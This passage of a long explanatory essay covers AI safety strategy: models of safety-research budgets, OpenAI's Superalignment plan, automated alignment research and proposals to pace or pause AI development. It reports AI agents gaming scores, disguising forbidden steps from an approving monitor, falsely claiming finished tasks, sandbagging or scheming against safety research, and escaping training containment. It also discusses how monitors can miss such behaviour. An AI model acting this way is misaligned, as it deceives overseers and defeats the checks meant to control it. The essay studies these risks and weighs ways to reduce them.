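Gan also describes a policy that does work if *a* is at least 0.69. For the first 12 months, the company uses all its computing power for safety work and doesn't advance its models. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original development path with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and it uses the rest for safety work. Its models reach every level of capability exactly a year late. At the lowest productivity for which the policy works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. But customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over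 five years. If *a* is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor rule one out.

The hazard ceiling allows more risk than it seems to. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe by the end. The policy carries much less risk because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time.

### What survives a change of assumptions

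The most secure result is that a minimum productivity exists. This follows whenever safety knowledge grows at a limited rate, the final model needs a certain amount of it, and the deadline is fixed. The exact minimum changes only moderately if development takes 36 months instead of 18. No policy works below 0.50, and learning first works at 0.59 or above, though customers lose 43% of five years' services instead of 13%. Lowering the estimate of the full-speed risk, even to 5%, doesn't change the minimum, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion.

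The case for learning first depends more on whether early knowledge carries over to stronger models. If half of it is lost, the policy works only when *a* is at least 1.07, which is more than the AI Futures Project's judgments imply. Ord and Ng worried about this weakness of early work. The loss matters less for deciding when to do a year of extra safety research. If half of early knowledge is lost and research also becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time for a 12-month safety pause is month 9, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

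Extra time can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a limit on capability research that delays the end of the period by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company runs dangerous models for longer and learns nothing from it. The effect of extra time is less certain when research is weak but still useful. At half the expected productivity, a company that slowed down just enough to stay under the ceiling would miss the deadline by at least a year. In one version of the calculation, the ceiling then raises the total risk by 6.6 points, because a low monthly risk lasts for many more months. In the other version, where weaker research also makes full-speed development more dangerous, the ceiling lowers the total risk by 5.4 points.

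The model leaves out serial work of the kind Soares describes. In the model, safety knowledge reduces the danger smoothly from the first month, whereas a theory that takes 25 years may give no protection until it is complete. If one essential step takes more than 30 months however much computing power a company uses, the two promises are incompatible. The model also assumes that somebody can measure the monthly risk well enough to enforce a ceiling, which no one can do today.

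### More safety research without a delay

Gan's other paper uses the same model and most of the same numbers, so it isn't independent support for the first. It asks whether computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level, but the company spends longer at every level and customers wait longer for better models. The regulator tries to minimise

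*P = 1 − e^(−H)*

where *P* is the chance of catastrophe and *H* is the sum of the hazards over the whole period. It must also keep to the 12-month deadline and a limit on the services that customers lose.

In the main example, customers may lose 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. That is enough to raise safety work's share of computing power from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Nearly tripling that computing power speeds up learning by only 36%, but over 18 months this adds as much knowledge as six and a half extra months at the old rate, without any delay.

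Doing more of the safety work early lowers the chance further, to 51%, for the same overall loss to customers. The company starts with over a third of its computing power in safety and cuts back to the usual 5% by the time capability is halfway to TED-AI. What the company learns early protects people for more of the period, and early safety work takes less from customers because the models are weaker then and the company has less computing power to give them.

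This preference for early work is fairly robust within the model. Safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period to reverse it. The preference could also reverse if people valued additional services less as they grew richer, because later safety spending would then be a smaller sacrifice.

The answer to who should give up computing power depends more on the assumptions. In the main example, capability research should give some up only if customers would get less than 63.5% of the computing power once TED-AI exists. This threshold hardly changes for periods of 9 to 36 months, and it doesn't depend on the full-speed risk. But if capability research starts with more than 64% of the computing power, it should give some up regardless of how much customers would get later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing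 costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be above or below 64%. A different assumption about how much customers value additional services can also reverse the answer.

A regulator doesn't need to know exactly how productive safety research is before choosing among these allocations. In ten versions of the model, the best fixed division chosen in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best division chosen with full knowledge. The gap grew to several points when safety research also made AI more capable. Soares objected to this kind of research.

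Both papers assume in their main results that the danger ends when TED-AI arrives, because an AI that is still under control could help people align its successors. When Gan instead assumes that the danger continues after that point, the same modest safety budget leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

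## Having AI do the safety research

In Gan's model, almost everything depends on how much a month of safety research achieves. A leading proposal for aligning superintelligence is to have AI systems do this research, since they might do in months what would take people years.

OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan, which was to build a trustworthy AI that did alignment research about as well as a person, and then use that AI to work out how to align a superintelligence.

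### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI divided the building of this automated alignment researcher into three steps:

1. Find a way to train a model on work that people struggle to judge. Other AI systems would help people mark the answers. The team would also study how a model trained on work that people can supervise behaves on work that they can't.
2. Check the resulting model with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
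3. Test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch the worst kinds of misalignment.

The company would then run the researcher on "vast amounts of compute" and use it to align more and more capable systems. It gave itself until July 2027 to solve the core technical problems.

Leike had earlier called such a system a "minimum viable product" for alignment, a business term for the simplest version of a product that is still worth having. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that people should aim for it first because an aligned human-level researcher should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher and have its help with the rest. They might also be able to build the researcher even if they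 couldn't build an aligned superintelligence themselves.

The researcher would be human-level only in the quality of its work, since a company could run thousands of fast copies at once. But Carlsmith's comparison covers how hard the two systems are to build, not whether people could tell that they had succeeded or would have time to use the researcher before somebody built something more dangerous.

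### What happened to the team

OpenAI had promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, cites six people familiar with the team who said that it never received anything close to that and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. The sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

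One source said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year for four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the final year. Even 20% every year would have become a smaller share of the company's total computing power as that total grew, because the promise covered only the computing power secured by 2023. If the total had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 1.25% of the total by July 2027.

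Sutskever lost his influence in November 2023, when he voted with the majority of OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman and the staff forced Altman's return. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever played no part in directing the team after that. He and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

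None of this is evidence about whether an automated researcher would work. OpenAI closed the team with more than three of its four years left, before any model could do much research alone. The team's main published experiment, in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, was part of the first step of the plan.

The events say more about OpenAI, which made a promise that it had not defined and that no outsider could enforce. Five of the sources said the shortages got worse after the fight over Altman, which might suggest that the team leader's part in that fight was the main cause. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start. If so, ordinary competition for chips is a better explanation, and a team at another company could easily have the same problem.

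That competition is also a weakness of the plan, whichever company carries it out. The plan needs the most computing power at the end, once the company has an AI that can do research. The same chips could then run the same AI on capability research, just when that research would be most valuable. A company that refused chips to 25 people in 2024 would find it much harder to reserve chips for safety research at that point.

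### What automated researchers have done so far

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of the idea at Anthropic with much stronger models. They picked ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), reward hacking, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training).

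For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. The agents shared a survey of earlier research, a forum and a leaderboard. Each proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, sent it for scoring and started again. The rules forbade them to copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

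On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

*c = (result after training − result before) ÷ (perfect result − result before)*

Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests by taking the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 57%, but the geometric mean would be 40%. A method scored zero if it made no improvement on at least one test. This made it hard to do well by fixing the model's behaviour on a single test. The team also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

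For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the small model on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced bad behaviour in most of the longer simulated conversations. But they did not remove the faults. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full group of agents achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

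Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, for good reason. The people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could see what worked and revise. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scoring error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it was. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might also have had better ideas.

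The study's case for the agents is stronger on cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for 48 hours costs about $960, plus the chips for training. One researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

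People may not need to choose the agents' starting point. Agents that began with an idea from one of the human researchers did no better in 30 runs than agents that chose their own direction in another 30. Both groups had read the same human research beforehand, however, so even the agents that chose their own direction had human ideas to work from.

Another experiment came closer to what OpenAI had planned, because the helper was slightly weaker than the model it worked on. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

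That is impressive for a helper working alone, but it doesn't mean Sonnet 5 did nearly all of Anthropic's alignment work in two and a half days. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which is when new faults often appear.

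A monitoring model also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated the tests, and others disguised a forbidden step to get it past the model that approved their code. The reported results include none of the detected cheating. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was also Opus 4.8 and may have had the same blind spots as the agents.

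### Research that a test can't mark

All of these agents had a score to improve, but much safety research has none. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it:

| Type of research | Example from AI safety | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a measured score | Reducing how often a model cheats | They read the score |
| Experimental science | Finding out whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere | They run more experiments and test predictions |
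| Conceptual research | Deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe to release | They think and argue about it, and often still disagree |

He is fairly optimistic about automating experimental work, because people have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology. Their record is much worse in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, and he expects some of the research needed for superintelligence to resemble those fields.

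Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI involved is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goal. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Training on human approval would leave the mistakes that reviewers can't spot, so the research might look flawless to them and still be wrong.

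Reviewers might also miss mistakes that no person would make. An agent that designs a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can work out that it is in a test. This is easy to fix once noticed, but a reviewer used to human work may not look for it. More obvious failures are still common on very hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished its task in 29% of samples.

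Even a collection of correct papers can lead to the wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming but that all rely on one assumption. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. A harmless model would pass the test in every paper, and a scheming one would pass each test half the time. If the model passes all ten tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The same ten passes then leave a 2.5% chance of scheming, a hundred times higher. More papers using that assumption could not reduce it below 2.4%.

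Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model may share more of them, and they can produce far more papers than people can check against one another. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes errors that come from shared assumptions. But if the error is believing that a powerful model is safe, its developer may deploy the model before anyone finds the error.

Carlsmith hopes to use research that people can check to develop better ways of judging research that they can't. For example, researchers could hide recent results in string theory from an AI, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results with its help. They could also have one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and measure how often an uninformed judge picks the true one. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments like these and keep the methods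 that work. Bowkis and colleagues also recommend tests on completed research that a model has not seen.

They disagree with Carlsmith about how much such tests would prove. A method that works on questions with known answers may fail on questions without them, and nobody could measure the failure directly. Carlsmith replies that the first automated researchers only have to match top human experts, so people don't yet need methods for judging work far beyond their own. The Anthropic study supports the first half of his plan, since agents already do well when they get a score for their work, but it gives no evidence on the second half.

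### Getting the helper first

An automated safety researcher is useful only if it is good enough to do the research, and people have reason to trust it, before anyone builds a system too dangerous to control. But an AI that is good at alignment research will probably be good at capability research too, so its arrival brings the dangerous system closer.

Carlsmith thinks there will probably be some period in which the helper exists and the danger doesn't. He expects any AI able to take control from people to be capable of expert alignment research as well, since it would eventually need to align its own successors. At some point before that, he reasons, somebody would have had a model that could do the research. How much they could get done depends on how much AI speeds up each kind of work:

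*safety work completed = time available at today's pace × (safety speed-up ÷ capability speed-up)*

In this hypothetical example, the dangerous system is 12 months away at today's pace when the helper arrives. The last column shows how long the completed safety work would take at today's pace.

| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Time left | Safety work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
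| As today | As today | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 times as fast | As today | 3 months | 3 months |
| 4 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 3 months | 12 months |
| 4 times as fast | 16 times as fast | 3 months | 4 years |

If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, it only makes up for the time lost to faster capability research. To get four years of safety work done in this example, AI must speed up safety research four times as much as capability research. Human checking makes that difficult. If people still do a tenth of the safety work at their old speed, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold, which limits the total to 30 months of safety work.

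Capability research may be easier to speed up than alignment research because its results are easier to check. A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong points out that companies can ultimately measure capability by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity the economy produces. They can also try again after a failed training run. For alignment, they have to rely on human judgment, and a failure may be permanent.

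Chen and colleagues give a more practical reason why safety research might fall behind. Their agents tried hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour of training, but serious faults in stronger models may appear only during work that lasts for days. Five agents working at once need 30 rounds to try 150 methods, which takes 15 hours if each round lasts half an hour and 90 days if each lasts three days. However, Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments, so a shortage of chips might slow them less.

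An AI that does safety research also has to be trustworthy from the start. A scheming model could sabotage the research or deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It might then help build a successor with the same hidden goal. If a company used each generation of AI to align the next, and each step independently had a 95% chance of working, the chance of all ten steps working in a chain of ten would be about 60%. At 99% per step, it would be about 90%.

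Companies are already giving AI agents more of the work while these questions remain open. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides this transfer into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. It finds that agents do most of the work and AI also does most of the reviewing. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still make the main decisions, such as whether to release a model.

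The small number of human reviews doesn't by itself show that the monitoring is bad. Much of the activity is presumably routine, and a good automatic filter could send the few serious cases to a person. The important measure is how many serious cases the whole system misses, and Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test that includes the human reviewers. They suggest planting known flaws in the agents' work and counting how many escape both the monitors and the people. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays.

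A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 records a week, they would need almost two years to read 5,000 flagged records, though a company would presumably bring in more people in an emergency. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

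Companies face strong pressure to remove people from the process. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so without the waiting they could finish five times as fast. A company that kept people in charge of safety research while a rival removed them from capability research would be in the situation shown in the second row of the table, unless its people could supervise the work without slowing it down. Carlsmith thinks this is possible in principle. The agents could keep working while people checked their results and stepped in only when they found a problem.

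The third step of OpenAI's plan was meant to show whether such supervision could be trusted. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests have recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned, including a model called Hacker-Opus. Better tests may succeed, but until they do, a passing result gives companies little basis for concluding that an AI is safe to put in charge of alignment research.

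### What can be left to a later AI

One argument for working only on alignment now is that people could ask an aligned superintelligence to solve many other problems. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept part of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Somebody who searches for new drugs by hand today will add little if AI soon does the job much faster. Nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for superintelligence to help manage it.

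Other dangers may arrive before that help. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. If it succeeded, the group would control the superintelligence developed later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, because AI could more easily help people who already have some power than overcome everyone on its own.

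Some solutions also take time, even with smarter advice. Countries may need years to negotiate a treaty, and officials who will have to make decisions during an intelligence explosion need time to learn about it. Governments are now setting rules for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many they build later. In other cases, people can postpone the problem. If countries agreed not to send probes to settle other star systems yet, they could wait for superintelligent advice on who should own those systems.

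People can't leave alignment to an aligned superintelligence, because building one requires solving alignment first. They can give parts of the work to weaker AI, as Anthropic's researchers did. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that preparation can make such help available sooner, and they recommend collecting specialised data and defining questions precisely. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few examples of good research to train on and few experts to judge the results. Chen's agents could start work on deception and sycophancy because people had already built tests for those faults. The agents would have had no score to improve if nobody had learned to measure the fault.

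## Gaining time by slowing development

A company that expects a dangerous system to arrive before it has finished the safety work can try to delay it. The company can pause development, or it can slow the growth of frontier capability without necessarily stopping it, which many people now call pacing. The time gained depends mostly on who takes part, because other developers keep going.

### How long each group could wait

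Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needed a large lead in AI partly so that it could spend some of it on safety. A project that reached the intelligence explosion well ahead of its rivals could spend extra months on alignment without falling behind. This plan needs nobody else's consent, but the lead limits how long the project can delay. A company six months ahead of a rival that develops AI at the same speed can delay by six months in total before the rival overtakes it, whether it stops completely or slows down over several years.

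According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei thinks the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how long larger groups could wait.

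| Who slows down | Who could catch up | Time before they do |
|---|---|---|
| One US company | Another US company | Usually a few months at most (Amodei) |
| All US companies | Chinese companies | 6 to 12 months (Amodei), or about 6 months (Scher and colleagues) |
| The US and China | The next most advanced developer | Probably a couple of years (Scher and colleagues) |
| All countries | A secret project | Potentially decades (Scher and colleagues) |

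The first three rows give the time rivals would need to reach the leaders' present level. Superintelligence could take them longer.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", which by most of these figures is more than US companies could safely gain by themselves. His plan therefore depends on China's progress slowing too, either through an agreement or because it lacks chips. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against companies that train models on the answers of a rival's models without permission.

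### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The essay links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by AI company employees.

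The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it and check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI promised to do the same.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

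According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. The second step needs help from the US government, because competitors who agree to slow development may break antitrust law. For the third, Amodei suggests a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and compares it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

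In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the rules would also cover models that companies use only internally. Elon Musk, who endorsed the September essay, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Covering internal models matters because a company that only withheld its best model from the public could still use it to build the next one.

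Amodei therefore wants companies to wait before they use a new model to develop stronger ones, at first for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. A fixed wait slows a feedback loop most when the loop is already accelerating. Suppose again that ten ever-faster doublings of software capability take about 18 months. If every doubling needed a new model, and the company did no capability research during the waits, nine waits of 75 days would extend the total to 40 months, while nine waits of 14 days would extend it to only 22 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older models.

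Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the proposed law but doubts it would be strong enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he worries that a company could meet a requirement for risk reports without revealing much. He also thinks the companies have already given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR's report on Anthropic had most of its best evidence removed, which shows how much such protection can hide from the public.

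### Waiting until conditions are met

A pause can also depend on a test result. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes that a developer stop some of its research when its model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told about the failure and pause related work, and each resumes only when it has adequate safeguards. This reduces the disadvantage to the company that finds the problem, which would otherwise have a reason not to look for it.

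OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November 2026. Altman and Brockman want developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each in a series of capability thresholds, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They also want to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, though the limits could rise as safeguards improve.

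To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

*perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)*

Here each *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. The score also depends on how developers divide up the text. If a model treats a word as one piece and gives it a probability of one in 100, its perplexity on that word is 100. If another model splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, although both models gave the whole word the same probability.

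InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Missing those gains is a serious weakness because much recent progress has come from such reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published scores with its own code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

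Christiano thinks people should probably slow AI development now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop it when that matters most. He doesn't say how long the slowdown should last. In his November lectures he also discussed transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Someone who expects safety research to be more productive with future models might prefer to delay development later instead. That would make sense if people could count on being able to stop at the right moment, but Christiano doubts they can.

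### An international halt

The MIRI draft proposes much more. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence before AI could automate AI research. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely. People could still use existing AI systems that the coalition considered safe.

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than a cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

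The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them would need about a week to reach the level that requires monitoring and two years to reach the level that is banned. Anyone trying to break the ban quickly would have to hide many more chips. Governments would look for them by tracing the supply chain, measuring electricity use, inspecting suspected sites and listening to whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need physical access to chips in monitored facilities.

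A limit on computation would become less effective as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given result kept falling by two-thirds each year, then after four years a training run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much computation at the start. The coalition would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily tell whether a mathematician is working on a better training method, so the draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research.

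Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but accept that the political will doesn't exist. They warn that faster algorithms and more widely distributed chips would make a later agreement harder to enforce. If they are right, even a government that only wants to keep the option of a halt has a reason to start counting chips now.

### The pauses of 2026

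Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise in a new version of its safety policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yet it held back Mythos from that month until June. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably used up a large part of Anthropic's lead of several months.

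OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face attack. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after further incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. A company that pauses after an incident has a fairly specific problem to fix, such as a barrier that an agent got past, and it can restart when the fix works.

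Anthropic's most recent delay had no such trigger. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January to improve alignment and protect its existing models from theft. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If these people worked on safety for only the six weeks of the delay, they would do as much as OpenAI's former 25-person Superalignment team could have done in about half a year. But a company would need nearly nine such delays to gain one year.

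Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the November schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which can use a new model immediately, and what counts as capability research, which has to wait 14 days. However, the company had already told investors in October, in its stock market prospectus, about a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement there could bring legal penalties, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

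Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This suggests that investors didn't expect the six weeks to do the company much harm, but the rise is hard to interpret because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

The White House accord of September puts little pressure on companies to do more, because it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for companies that break it. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Until such standards exist, the most cautious company loses ground to its competitors.

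### If rivals keep going

Opponents of a slowdown think the United States would lose power to rival countries, as well as business. President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called for policies that speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals. If the first country to build superintelligence can dominate the others, a lead of even a few months could decide the outcome, and a country that fell behind because it was cautious could not catch up.

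An agreement with China could remove this problem, but the first Chinese reactions were hostile. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to restrain Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for export controls makes that suspicion easy to understand. The controls would give US companies time to slow down, but they may also make China less willing to agree to a slowdown.

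Rendall and colleagues reply that racing has its own dangers: the United States might lose, fear of a sudden shift in power might start a war, and both countries might cut back on safety until neither could control what it had built. Rendall and colleagues also think China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so American policy meant to win such a race could provoke it. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

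The choice also depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with a loss of control. As an invented example, suppose racing raises the chance that the United States gets there first from 60% to 90%, but raises the chance that the winner loses control from 10% to 30%:

| Outcome | US slows down | US races |
|---|---|---|
| US first and in control | 54% | 63% |
| China first and in control | 36% | 7% |
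| Nobody in control | 10% | 30% |

Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control should prefer the race. But on a scale where losing control is worth 0 and an American success is worth 1, slowing down is better for anyone who values a Chinese success above about 0.31. People who accept the same probabilities can therefore reasonably disagree about the policy.

### Stored chips and ideas

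A pause may also gain less time than it lasts. According to McAleese (2022) in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, one thing that could make AI more dangerous is a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that developers have not yet fully used. If companies kept buying chips during a pause, they could train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended.

The growth rates behind the forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much time a pause would gain. If all research stopped for two years but computing power kept growing 4.5-fold a year, companies would restart with 20 times as much. Computing power and better methods together normally contribute a factor of about 40 a year, so the extra computing power would make up for about ten months of missed progress almost at once, and the pause would gain only about 14 months. People would also have less chance to learn from models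 of intermediate ability, which those who trust gradual correction rely on.

Restricting chips as well reduces this problem, as does making companies increase the size of their models gradually after a pause. Pacing avoids most of it because companies keep training new models, only more slowly. Even without these limits, the overhang would not bring superintelligence earlier than if there had been no pause, unless the pause somehow led people to build more chips or find better methods. The overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a badly designed pause than to slower development in general.

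### Lives lost to delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, delaying it by even six weeks would result in about seven million more deaths at the present rate.

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the worry about control, has developed this objection furthest. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people alive now. In his simplest model, they have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and people then died only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect about 1,400 years. Going ahead would raise average life expectancy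 as long as

*(1 − chance of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40*

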